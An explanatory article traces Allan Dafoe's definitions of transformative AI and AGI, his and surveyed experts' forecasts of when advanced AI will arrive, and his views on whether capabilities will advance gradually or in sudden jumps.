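# Allan Dafoe on AGI timelines, transformative AI and the pace of progress

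## Who Allan Dafoe is, and what he means by transformative AI and AGI

Allan Dafoe is a political scientist who studies how governments and companies should handle advanced artificial intelligence (AI). According to his Oxford Martin School profile, he is Director of Frontier Safety and Governance at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. "Frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Dafoe's academic work began with technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than people's choices do. He then worked as a professor at Yale on peace between great powers, and on reputation and honour as motives for war. At Oxford he became founding director of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which has since become an independent non-profit. He also helped found the Cooperative AI Foundation,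 which promotes AI systems that are good at solving cooperation problems.

When he joined DeepMind in 2021, he was already informally advising Demis Hassabis, then its chief executive, and Shane Legg, one of its founders. (Hassabis became chairman in August 2026, as Axios reported in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).) In an interview published in 2025, Dafoe told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice non-profit with a podcast, that he could be more useful inside the company because a great deal depends, at pivotal moments, on who is present and what ideas they bring. He at one time led DeepMind's Long-term Strategy and Governance Team, according to *Allan Dafoe*, a profile by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. His current team tests models for dangerous capabilities, advises on rules and institutions, and tries to anticipate what more powerful AI will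 bring. His move to DeepMind matters when reading his definitions, because he was the main author of the 2018 ones as an Oxford academic, while most of the later ones come from papers with many co-authors, all or nearly all of them at a company trying to build what they define.

### Why the target comes first

A forecast that AI will "arrive" by some year can be right or wrong only if the forecaster says what is supposed to arrive. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), a research agenda for what was then a very small field, opens with experts' odds that AI will soon transform the world on the scale of the nuclear or even the industrial revolution. In a footnote, Dafoe explains that the experts had given those odds for AI that is better than all humans at all tasks. These two events could happen years apart, in either order. AI might upend the balance of power while still failing at many things people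 do easily, or it might outperform everyone in the laboratory and change little outside it for a while.

Lawmakers face the same difficulty. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, lists 101 definitions across 69 terms for advanced AI, and gives an example of the problems a badly chosen definition caused. In the 1990s, American export controls set the threshold for a "high-performance computer" at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Chips kept improving, and officials had to revise the threshold six times within a decade.

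### Transformative AI in the 2018 agenda

Dafoe focused first on transformative AI, which he defined as "advanced AI that could lead to radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power". By "advanced" he meant only that the systems would be substantially more capable, and more dangerous, than those of 2018. He left open whether they would be general. The definition therefore depends almost entirely on the meaning of "radical". Other writers used "transformative" for anything from the mundane reorganisation of an industry to an upheaval like the agricultural revolution, and Dafoe placed his own use between the two in a footnote. He called changes at the top of that range "revolutionary impacts".

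His reasons were partly tactical, since a broader concept would let people who worried about extreme outcomes join the wider discussion of AI, which mostly concerned smaller effects. He admitted that researchers might then lose sight of the largest impacts and dilute their efforts. But he thought a very high bar would cause people to miss the beginning of something big. He pointed out that the first domesticated plants and the first steam engines would not have looked revolutionary to most people. He also cited penicillin, which took about ten years to go from Alexander Fleming's discovery to a demonstration good enough to win over a major funder. In his view, transformation did not require any one impressive machine, because ordinary automation could put enough people out of work to cause a crisis on the scale of the Great Depression.

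Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, compare this definition with others. Holden Karnofsky, writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2016, had required a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Within a year of the agenda, Dafoe raised his own threshold almost to that level. In 2019 he and Baobao Zhang described transformative AI as systems whose long-term impacts "may be as profound as the industrial revolution". Karnofsky's definition also requires that AI "precipitates" a transition, so nobody can be sure that a system qualifies until the transition is under way, whereas Dafoe's requires only that AI "could lead" to one. Dafoe's wording is better suited to preparing in advance, but it makes a forecast much harder to score.

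Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone found all these definitions "somewhat ambiguous". This seems fair, since "radical" is nearly as vague as "transformative", and it is unclear what would make a change comparable to the industrial revolution. They propose starting with changes that are irreversible in practice, meaning that no group could undo them even with the will, the knowledge and the resources. They then separate these changes by breadth. Nuclear weapons permanently altered war and diplomacy but had no comparable reach in the economy. Electricity spread through nearly every industry. The industrial revolution changed the path of economic growth itself. Dafoe's 2018 definition allows for all three kinds of change, but the 2019 wording allows only for the last, so a timeline based on the 2018 definition could be much shorter.

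### From broad reasoning to a grid of levels

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) was a secondary concept in the 2018 agenda, where Dafoe described it as AI that can reason broadly across domains. The idea rested on a hypothesis, which he attributed to "many thinkers", that most fast learning depends on some common core faculty. On this view, a machine with only a four-year-old's level of this faculty could master new fields quickly by combining it with superhuman memory, speed and access to information. Dafoe distinguished AGI from human-level ability. A machine could in principle reason generally but less well than an adult, and a set of specialised systems could beat people at many tasks without general reasoning. He expected the two to occur together in practice because so many problems seem to require general reasoning.

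He thought the concept mattered strategically to the extent that three things were true:

- the abilities that make up AGI come as a bundle;
- AGI has transformative effects, such as setting off rapid progress across the board;
- AGI arrives early in the sequence of transformative capabilities.

He found the effects plausible but doubted that the abilities would arrive together, because general reasoning might come in several kinds, with machines far ahead of people in some and behind in others. He also doubted that AGI would arrive early, because it could be much harder to build than "super-surveillance AI" or "super-hacking AI", which would then change the world first. Those doubts partly explain why he built the agenda around transformative AI. He used "superintelligence" for AI that is vastly better than humans at all important tasks.

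Five years later, Dafoe and seven co-authors gave a quite different account in *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the "Levels of AGI". They reviewed nine existing definitions, from Alan Turing's imitation game to OpenAI's charter, whose test is whether autonomous systems outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and drew six principles from them. One is to judge a system by what it can do and ignore how it does it, which removes "reasoning" from the definition. Another is to consider potential rather than deployment, so a system that can do the work is AGI even if nobody allows it to. They keep the 2018 emphasis on learning new skills, which they treat as a prerequisite for generality.

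The framework is a grid with two dimensions, performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill. If the task is writing English, for example, the system is compared only with people fluent in English. Generality is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given level of performance.

| Level | Standard of performance | Narrow example (2023) | General example (2023) |
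|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | not applicable | calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1: Emerging | equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | none |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | none |
| 4: Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | none |
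| 5: Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold | none (this cell is superintelligence) |

On these two dimensions, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold is Superhuman and Narrow, because it predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence better than the world's top scientists can, and does nothing else. The ChatGPT of September 2023 wrote short essays at the Competent level but did worse at mathematics and factual accuracy. A system's overall rating is the level it reaches on *most* tasks, so ChatGPT was an Emerging AGI. Morris and colleagues thought that Competent AGI came closest to what most earlier writers had meant by AGI, and that it might bring rapid social change.

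The grid has a serious gap for forecasters because Morris and colleagues did not say which tasks make up generality or what share of them a system must pass. They expected the share to be very high, though probably not 100%. Two people can therefore accept the grid and still disagree by years about when a system enters a cell. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports a related criticism from Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, that the grid divides generality only into "narrow" and "general", where they would use five degrees. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), they also point out that generality alone does not change a society. The technology must also keep improving, spread through the economy and prompt other inventions around it.

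### Why he now prefers "AGI"

By the time of his interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe had come to object to "transformative AI", previously his main term. He said it usually means AI with an economic impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, and that a narrow system could have such an impact, or pose a catastrophic risk, without being generally intelligent.

The super-hacking AI in his 2018 agenda could be transformative without being AGI. Suppose it can break into almost any computer network, and the state that owns it can switch off a rival's air defences and read its diplomats' messages. That radical change in power would make the system transformative AI by the 2018 definition. But if it cannot draft a contract or plan a lesson, and cannot learn to, it belongs beside AlphaFold in the grid as a Superhuman Narrow AI. A forecast of transformative AI for the year the system appeared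 would then be correct, even though AGI had not yet arrived.

In 2018, though, the breadth of "transformative AI" was its appeal. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone consider it the term's main advantage over "AGI", because it directs attention to any system with extreme effects, human-like or not. The disagreement is about the term's purpose. A broad term suits someone who wants warning of any upheaval, but in 2025 Dafoe wanted a name for something more specific, the point at which machines can take over most of the work that people do. By his account, people then leave the roles in which they acted as a natural check on what happens, and human ability no longer limits what anyone can get done.

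In the interview, Dafoe defines AGI as an AI system that is better than humans at most tasks, and he treats the terms of that definition as adjustable. "Most" could mean 50% or 99%. He would set it high but below 100%, because AI may not master a few odd tasks until long after its main effects have arrived. He would usually compare the AI with people skilled at the task, since that is the standard employers care about. AGI therefore covers many possible systems, in a "corner" of a space with many dimensions, and he calls it a fallacy to picture a single machine with human strengths and weaknesses. One AGI might be far better than humans at materials science but an amateur at cooperation, while another might be the reverse, and he thinks it matters which kind people build first.

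Critics reply that a term with so many adjustable criteria doesn't define much. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) tabulates some of the competing definitions, including one that requires AI to beat the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. The definition from Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, which appears in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Dafoe answered that the Levels paper had rigorously stated what most people already meant, and that he had rarely seen an alternative word for the same thing. This is a better reply to the charge that the term is empty than to the charge that people who use it set different thresholds.

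A second objection, from economics, is that developers who aim at human-like AI will build substitutes for workers, when they could complement human labour by building systems as unlike us as possible. Dafoe made this case himself, using AlphaFold as an example of a useful system that takes nobody's job, and partly conceded it, saying that developers should arguably be trying to build such systems. He was less persuaded that narrow systems are the better path in general, because he expects general ones to win out. That is a prediction about what firms will do, so it doesn't answer the economists' advice about what they should do.

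The papers Dafoe co-authored in 2026 change the standards again. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) acknowledges that there is still no clear framework for measuring progress toward AGI. It proposes testing systems on ten mental faculties, including memory, reasoning, attention and social cognition, and plotting their scores against those of a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a report with fourteen authors, uses "AGI" for roughly median human performance on most cognitive tasks. It equates this with Competent AGI, but the 2023 standard for that level was the median of *skilled* adults. The difference is large in fields such as programming and tax law, where the median adult can do very little.

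The bar for superintelligence, by contrast, has risen. In the 2023 grid, it had to outperform every individual human. Genewein and colleagues require it to outperform large organisations, for example tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology. They think a series of transformations between AGI and superintelligence may be more likely than a single large step. Under these definitions, a forecaster could predict an early date for AGI and a late one for superintelligence, yet expect most of the upheaval to happen between them.

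## When advanced AI may arrive: his statements from 2017 to 2026

In 2017 Dafoe, then at Yale, spoke about AI and international politics at EA Global, a conference of the effective altruism movement. According to the summary of the talk, superhuman AI in "strategically relevant domains" was likely within several decades, and some experts thought it would take two decades. Dafoe gave two estimates of his own in the talk.

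One came from a graph that the inventor Ray Kurzweil drew in 2001, showing how many calculations per second a thousand dollars would buy. Dafoe had added four points for the years since, and they were still close to Kurzweil's exponential curve. The graph also compares computing power to the brains of mice, humans and all of humanity. Dafoe did not trust that comparison, because intelligence has many dimensions and machines could become superhuman in some domains long before others. He thought the graph was right that "big things are going to happen with machine intelligence" at some point between 2020 or 2025 and 2080. That prediction would be hard to prove wrong, because the range is so wide and he did not define "big things".

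His other estimate is closer to a forecast. He had just shown the audience a survey in which AI researchers gave a 10–20% chance that machines would be better than all humans at every task within 10 or 20 years. He said that on reflection this seemed right to him, and not only because of the survey. This appears to be the nearest he has come to publishing a personal probability. If the lower figure goes with the shorter period, he was giving about 10% by 2027 and 20% by 2037. He used the figures only to argue that the subject deserved a lot of resources, and it made little difference to that argument which figure was right.

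### The 2016 survey of researchers

Dafoe had helped to run the survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the answers of 352 researchers, 21% of the 1,634 contacted. All had published at one of two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. The team defined high-level machine intelligence as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". An earlier survey's definition required only a machine that could do most human professions as well as a typical person.

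Some respondents named the years by which they thought the chance of arrival would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and others gave the chance of arrival by three set years. Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. Counting from the survey in mid-2016, the average reached 10% after nine years, in 2025, and 50% after 45 years, in 2061. Respondents disagreed a great deal. Those who had taken their first degree in Asia put the 50% point 30 years away, while those who had taken theirs in North America put it 74 years away. Seniority and citations did not predict a researcher's answer.

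Grace and colleagues instead asked a random subset of respondents when it would be possible to build machines that do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every job, so the date for jobs should be no later than the date for tasks. Yet the average forecast for jobs reached 50% only after 122 years, 77 years later than the forecast for tasks. Many respondents probably had no settled view, and the question about occupations probably made them think of particular jobs that seem hard to automate. Dafoe quoted the result for tasks in his talk, in his 2018 agenda and in a 2018 interview. The forecast for jobs gave a 10% chance of arrival within twenty years, compared with 25% in the agenda.

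The sample was probably not the survey's main weakness. Grace and colleagues kept the survey short, left its subject out of the invitation, and compared the respondents with about 400 researchers who had not replied, finding only small differences in seniority, citations, gender and country of origin. A separate survey by Toby Walsh in 2017 gave similar 50% dates, 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists. It is less clear whether such people can forecast AI at all. Grace and colleagues cite research in which political experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation, though they point out that technical progress is often quite regular. Some of the shorter forecasts can now be checked, and at least one was too cautious. The researchers expected AI to write high-school essays by 2026, but Morris and colleagues judged that by September 2023 ChatGPT already wrote short essays as well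 as the median skilled adult.

### The 2018 agenda and interview

Dafoe opened his August 2018 agenda with his own forecast that AI is "likely to become superhuman at most important tasks within this century". A few pages later he added that, unless something interrupts development, AI will probably bring a transition this century on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. He gave no numerical probability for either forecast, and both extend to 2100.

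Dafoe takes the odds of about 10% within ten years and 25% within twenty from the survey. He acknowledges in a footnote that they are for machines that beat all humans at all tasks, while his sentence is about radical transformation. Such machines could certainly transform the world, but so could much less capable ones, such as his super-hacking AI. Anyone who accepts the survey's odds should therefore treat them as a minimum for the event in Dafoe's sentence. Slow adoption doesn't change this, because he wrote about capabilities that *could* transform the world, whether or not anyone uses them.

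In the footnote he warned readers not to treat the forecasts as especially reliable. Nobody had shown that the respondents were calibrated, meaning that events they call 10% likely happen about one time in ten. Nor were they experts in forecasting or in how AI develops on a large scale. He added, informally, that the median of "other more careful approaches" gives a similar timeline. He did not name these approaches, so readers cannot check the remark, but it is consistent with his telling the EA Global audience that he had reasons besides the survey to think its odds were about right.

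Dafoe also asked readers to imagine that, a year later, a leading laboratory sees profound progress coming and concludes that a big push would probably give it superhuman capabilities in strategic domains within 6 to 24 months. If that year is counted from August 2018, the capabilities would arrive between early 2020 and the summer of 2021. He called the scenario "not implausible" and meant it as something to prepare for, not as a prediction.

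Dafoe was more openly unsure in a May 2018 interview for 80,000 Hours, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). When Wiblin asked when AI would be dramatically better, Dafoe answered, "Basically, we don't know." He said humanity has never watched machine intelligence emerge and has no other civilisations to observe, so there are no past cases from which to estimate a frequency. He cited the survey again, this time giving its figures as roughly 10% within ten years and 30% within 25. He did not consider the survey authoritative, but he said anyone who took it as a reasonable basis for belief ought to take the possibility seriously.

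He also used the Atari game Frostbite as an example of a forecast that would have failed badly. AI systems played it far below human level from 2013 to mid-2015. Someone who extended that trend might have expected human-level play between 2050 and 2100, but systems reached and passed human level in the course of a year. Dafoe had made a similar mistake. He used to end conversations about AI by telling people not to worry, because machines were still worse than humans at Go, and he planned to start working on AI once he had tenure. When DeepMind revealed its Go-playing system AlphaGo in 2016, he decided he couldn't wait for tenure.

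### Forecasts from the public, and from researchers again

Dafoe next helped to collect forecasts from the public. *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter of his 2019 report with Baobao Zhang, reports the answers of 2,000 Americans. The median respondent gave a 54% chance that high-level machine intelligence would exist by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. Among the 195 respondents with a degree in computer science or engineering, the medians were 50%, 70% and 73%.

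Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, surveyed experts again in late 2019. Dafoe, one of the seven authors, was at DeepMind by the time they published the results. The team also recontacted the 352 researchers surveyed in 2016, and could match the answers of 49 of them across the two surveys.

| Who answered, and when | Milestone | Year the combined forecast reaches 50% |
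|---|---|---|
| 352 researchers, 2016 | machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 |
| a subset of the same researchers, 2016 | machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2138 |
| 2,000 Americans, 2018 | machines do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human | 2026 |
| 289 researchers, 2019 | machines do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them | 2060 |
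| 49 of the 2016 researchers, again in 2019 | same as the 2016 tasks question | 2076 (2062 when first asked) |

The researchers surveyed in 2019 had a much easier milestone to forecast than those in 2016, since machines no longer had to do everything, or do it more cheaply, yet they gave almost the same year. Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign that expert opinion was stable. It could also mean that researchers had become more cautious and that the easier question hid the change. The 49 people who answered the original question twice lend some support to that reading, because their date moved 14 years later, but the group is so small that the shift is not statistically significant. But researchers brought forward their forecasts for several individual tasks. For example, the 50% date for an AI-written *New York Times* bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034.

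Zhang and Dafoe doubted that the looser definition explained why the public's dates were so much earlier than the experts'. They pointed to a 2017 pilot survey of Americans, which gave a median chance of 44% by 2027, and said that it had used the experts' definition. But the question they print is about computers with the intelligence of "an average human being", which is much less demanding than doing every task better than human workers, so the pilot doesn't settle the matter. Walsh's survey is better evidence that laypeople expect AI sooner. Readers of a news article about AI put the 50% date at 2039, against 2061 for the experts.

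### Google DeepMind's dates and his own silence

Since joining DeepMind, Dafoe seems to have said less about dates. In an interview that 80,000 Hours published in 2025, he discusses AGI's definition and effects in detail but gives no year for its arrival.

In April 2025, Dafoe and a large group of other Google DeepMind researchers published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. Fortune (2025) quoted them saying they were "highly uncertain" when powerful AI systems would arrive, but found it "plausible" that this would happen by 2030. Axios presented the same statement as a warning from Google in *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025). As a co-author, Dafoe presumably accepts that 2030 is plausible. But "plausible" could mean a 10% chance or a 60% one, and researchers can write a long paper on safety techniques together without agreeing on a number. A 10%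 chance by 2030 would be close to the odds he endorsed in 2017, which were about 10% by 2027.

Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, has been much more specific. In April 2026 he saw a very good chance of AGI within five years. A month later he said four years or even sooner, which Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) linked to growing confidence in the industry's technical approach. In June he said three to five years, give or take a year. By October he had cut this to two to three years in an interview with the *Wall Street Journal*, according to a Chinese news report, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). The later end of his forecast moved from 2031 to 2029 in six months.

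Accounts of what Hassabis means by AGI differ slightly. 澎湃新闻 describes a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, describes human-level cognition "across a broad range of abilities", which would be easier to reach. Both descriptions leave out physical work and cost, which respondents to the 2016 survey had to consider. Dafoe is not committed to Hassabis's dates.

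Researchers at Google and DeepMind now have their own forum for such questions, the DeepMind Institute, which launched on 16 September 2026 (Curi, 2026, *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*). Shane Legg, James Manyika and Hassabis introduced it with the words "As we near AGI". Dafoe wrote none of its five opening essays, and the institute cautions in a disclaimer that none of them should be taken as Google's official view. In an essay from the following week, *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest that AGI may come as societies of AI agents whose collective abilities exceed those of any one model. If so, people may struggle to agree on the year AGI arrived, even afterwards, because there would be no single system to point to.

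### How the 2018 odds look now

At the end of 2026, machines still do not meet the survey's definition, which is doing every task better and more cheaply than people. This does not count against the researchers' forecast, because on average they gave a 10% chance that machines would do so by 2025.

The agenda's figures, a 10% chance within ten years and 25% within twenty, also imply a chance of about 17% for the second decade if the event does not happen in the first. This is the 15-point difference between the two figures divided by the 90% chance that the first decade passes without the event. Counting from the 2016 survey, the second decade runs from 2026 to 2036.

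This now looks too low. Hassabis is hardly neutral, and his forecast covers only cognition. But suppose he has a 50% chance of being right about 2029 and, if he is, machines have a 50% chance of mastering all the remaining tasks in the next seven years. That alone gives 25%, without counting cases where he is wrong by a few years.

The event in Dafoe's own sentence is harder to judge because of the word "could". In February 2026, for example, Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that Hassabis runs, reported that its software was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 at predicting how proteins bind to drug-like molecules in the hardest cases. It raised $2.1 billion in May, but was still planning to apply for its first human trial by the end of the year. If its drugs turn out to work, a capability that could radically change welfare may have existed within Dafoe's ten years, which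 run to August 2028, before it had improved any patient's health.

The American public's 50% date was 2026, which was too early but much closer to Hassabis's forecast than the researchers' 2060. This probably wasn't foresight, since few respondents can have had a detailed view of how the technology would develop.

The best argument for later dates is that current methods may not be enough. Fortune's coverage of the 2030 statement cited Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, who argues that systems based on large language models cannot match human intelligence across all domains. He says they lack, among other things, common sense and the ability to learn from only a few examples. Models have improved a great deal since then, so a list of their failures in early 2025 is weak evidence today. But a system can become excellent at many tasks and still learn inefficiently, in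 which case it would take longest to master the tasks with little training data. Hassabis said in April 2026 that computing power was the biggest bottleneck, which would make his dates depend on how fast companies can build data centres as well as on research. A sceptic could accept all the recent progress and still expect the last tasks, especially physical ones, to take decades. A few such tasks would be enough to postpone the date under the survey's definition, but not under the one Dafoe gave in 2025, which requires AI to be better than humans at *most* tasks.

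## How fast and how suddenly capabilities may advance

Forecasters who agree on the year AGI will arrive can still disagree about whether capabilities will improve gradually over a long series of systems or advance little until a breakthrough lets machines do nearly everything at once. Dafoe put this question first in the technical part of his 2018 agenda. He reasoned that if most transformative capabilities arrive together, there is little point in studying which will come first.

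### How progress could jump

Dafoe listed several overlapping ways in which progress could be both rapid and broad. The simplest is that many tasks depend on one underlying capability. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, had already brought advances in image recognition, translation, speech recognition and game playing, which had seemed like separate problems. He thought a big advance in transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned on one task to another, might do the same for many more areas. Powerful capabilities could also arrive in clusters, because they help one another or because the same unsolved problem holds them all back.

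Jumps could also come from complements, which are inputs that are worth little without each other. Powered flight, for example, had to wait for a good enough internal-combustion engine. In a footnote, Dafoe illustrated this with a function in which progress equals the smallest of three inputs, min(X, Y, Z). He left the inputs unnamed, but X could be the learning method, Y computing power and Z data. His two examples then fit together as successive stages:

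| Stage | Method (X) | Computing power (Y) | Data (Z) | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only data is available | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Computing power arrives | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The method arrives | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the first stage the data is an overhang, an unused stock that cannot help until the other inputs catch up. Adding computing power makes no visible difference. When the method then improves, progress jumps from 0 to 1, although the other two inputs were just as necessary. Someone tracking all three inputs would know before the jump that only one was missing, which the last column alone doesn't show.

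Even with complementary inputs, progress jumps only if the missing input arrives suddenly, as Dafoe said had happened when researchers released a single large training dataset for a task. If the method instead improved by a tenth each year, progress would also rise by a tenth each year. Dafoe also described several possible overhangs. After an algorithmic breakthrough, people could switch computers bought for other purposes to AI, or an aggressive group could seize poorly secured ones. Science textbooks had already been digitised, so a machine could use them as soon as it was able to learn from them. There might even be an overhang of undiscovered algorithms, since one fairly simple change had already produced massive improvements on Atari games. In practice, inputs can partly replace one another, for example when more computing power makes up for a weaker method, so real jumps should be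 smaller than the function implies.

AI could speed up the research that produces the next AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. Dafoe's condition for a highly recursive process was an "autoregressive parameter persistently above 1". This parameter measures how much of an improvement carries over to the next generation. If it is 0.5, a one-unit improvement adds half a unit to the next generation, a quarter to the one after, and soon almost nothing. If it is 1.1, the improvement adds 1.1 units, then 1.21, and keeps growing. A small difference in how much AI helps researchers could therefore determine whether the gains fade or keep growing.

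Finally, investment could surge, or training a system could take far more computing power than running it. In the second case, the computers that trained the system could run thousands of copies as soon as training ended, so a new capability could become widespread almost immediately.

### The case for gradual progress

Dafoe cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for arguments in favour of rapid, general progress. On the other side he cited the economist Robin Hanson, the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Ben Goertzel, and Katja Grace, the lead author of the 2016 survey. He said the history of AI and of technology in general could support the sceptics, since progress tends to be gradual, piecemeal, uneven and spread over many places. If that continues, some transformative capabilities will arrive long before others.

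Dafoe described the sceptics as doubting rapid general progress that is "spatially local", meaning concentrated in one place or project. Someone could agree with them and still expect the world as a whole to advance quickly.

Dafoe wrote that transformative changes might arrive gradually over the coming decades, or more suddenly and unexpectedly, and he did not choose between the two. He expected AI's abilities to remain uneven, since game-playing programs were vastly better than people at some games and vastly worse at others. This puts him closer to the sceptics on how broad those abilities will be, though not necessarily on how fast they will advance.

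Dafoe's September 2020 essay *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact* describes three perspectives on advanced AI. The superintelligence perspective concerns one or a few systems that are far more capable than people. He thought it most useful for scenarios with a "fast takeoff", in which AI becomes overwhelmingly capable in a short time, for instance by improving itself. The ecology perspective concerns a world of many different AI systems that together come to exceed human abilities. His examples were Hanson's *Age of Em*, in which machine workers displace people without any single moment of takeover, and Eric Drexler's prediction of many superhuman but narrow services. The general-purpose technology perspective compares AI to steam power or electricity, where even mundane systems can transform economies and military power as they spread.

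Dafoe saw value in all three but didn't assign them probabilities. They can all be partly right, because ordinary AI might reshape politics before any superintelligence emerges. He was writing mainly for people concerned with humanity's long-term future, many of whom came to the subject through superintelligence. He urged them to prepare for more conventional scenarios too.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which Dafoe wrote with Google DeepMind colleagues, takes a more definite position. It assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that capabilities do not usually jump by large amounts. It also assumes that AI will not stop at human level and that improvement may accelerate, which can happen without large jumps.

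The continuity assumption supports the paper's focus on foreseeable risks and on safety methods that can be developed with current or near-future systems. The paper argues that if capabilities don't leap, these risks should not come as a surprise. But a safety team may see a danger coming and still run out of time if a year's progress now takes a month. The paper concedes that it would be better to cover later developments too, such as automated researchers devising the safety measures.

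### Scaling laws and general models

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe called scaling laws "our generation's Moore's law". Moore's law is the long-running exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Scaling laws are formulas relating a model's size, training data and computing power to its loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Dafoe found their predictions of loss extraordinarily precise.

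However, smooth progress in loss can produce sudden changes in usefulness. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, gave the example of a self-driving car, which is useless in practice at 99% accuracy. It might need to be 99.999% accurate, and nobody knows in advance how much accuracy is enough. Dafoe agreed and added that an AI system may do a task well but still cost too much to fit into an existing workplace.

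The trends behind the formulas can also change. In his 2018 agenda, Dafoe cited a finding that the computing power used to train leading systems was doubling every 3.5 months, or growing about elevenfold a year. Genewein and colleagues, including Dafoe, wrote that computing power for the largest training runs had grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. Over eight years, the faster rate would multiply computing power by about 180 million, and the slower one by about 66,000. Dafoe warned in 2018 that extrapolation works best when the underlying dynamics stay the same and the input clearly maps onto outcomes that matter.

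Genewein and colleagues combine three trends into a measure called effective compute. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, investment in hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms do the same work with a third of the computation. Multiplying these gains gives 11.25-fold annual growth, which they round down to 10. At that rate, effective compute would grow 10-billion-fold in ten years. They do not claim to know how this would affect capabilities, which might grow exponentially or only linearly with effective compute.

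Dafoe also thinks the timing of breakthroughs depends largely on when computing becomes cheap. The basic ideas for training neural networks existed long before they had much effect, because computers were too expensive. He argued that once computing is cheap, any doctoral student can experiment, so somebody is likely to find the breakthrough soon. If he is right, a large overhang of computing power should rarely build up for long. The argument is weaker for ideas whose benefits appear only in very large training runs, which few students can afford.

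His view of generality also became firmer. In 2018 he left open whether the abilities making up AGI would come as a bundle. By the time of the interview he had seen large language models succeed across many subjects, and he pointed out that the best model for poetry was often the best for history or for writing emails too. He attributed this to spillover, where what a model learns from poetry can improve its philosophy. He believed the returns to generality had not yet peaked.

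This supports the first mechanism in his 2018 list, a common capability behind many tasks. In that agenda he also reported the opposing view of Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thought specialised defensive systems would dominate general ones. Dafoe accepted that specialisation could return, because a coding model may not need to know history, and a smaller model without that knowledge would be cheaper to run. So far the evidence favours Dafoe. Genewein and colleagues observe that the "specialists" in today's teams of AI agents are often the same general model with different instructions, and that these teams often gain from working in parallel, without real specialisation.

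### AI that does AI research

Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that AGI would probably arrive around the same time as AI capable of "radically recursive self-improvement". He did not think one required the other, since a narrow system might be able to do machine learning research and little else. But if the two arrive together, society may have little time to adjust to AGI before much more capable AI follows.

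However, Dafoe said that in surveys AI researchers often expect their own field to be automated last, sometimes well after human-level AI. He said this might be bias, since everyone thinks their own job is especially hard, or they might be right that improving AI will be the last thing machines fully take over. He didn't say why they might be right, but one possible reason is that as long as there is some task machines can't do, people will still have work to do on making AI better at it.

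A third possible explanation is that respondents who put AI research later than human-level AI were inconsistent, as they had been in 2016 about tasks and occupations. This would follow if human-level AI means machines that beat people at *every* task, since AI research is one of those tasks.

Evidence from 2026 counts against the idea that AI research would be the last field affected by AI. According to Genewein and colleagues, AI already helps write research code and plan and analyse experiments. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, found faster ways to multiply matrices, the main calculation in training neural networks, and improved circuits in production chips. In another project, AI translated Bun, a software tool with 500,000 lines of code, into a different programming language in under two weeks. AI also used the proof-checking language Lean to write a proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis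 conjecture about quantum speed-ups.

These examples don't show when people will stop contributing to AI research, which the respondents had been asked to predict. The result in each example is fairly easy to check: a program runs, a proof passes the checker or a circuit gets faster. Genewein and colleagues describe the automation of AI research as having "only just begun", and think self-improvement may stall for lack of equally good ways to score general intelligence, especially above human level. That gives some support to Dafoe's second explanation, because the parts of research that depend on judging what is worth doing could remain with people longest.

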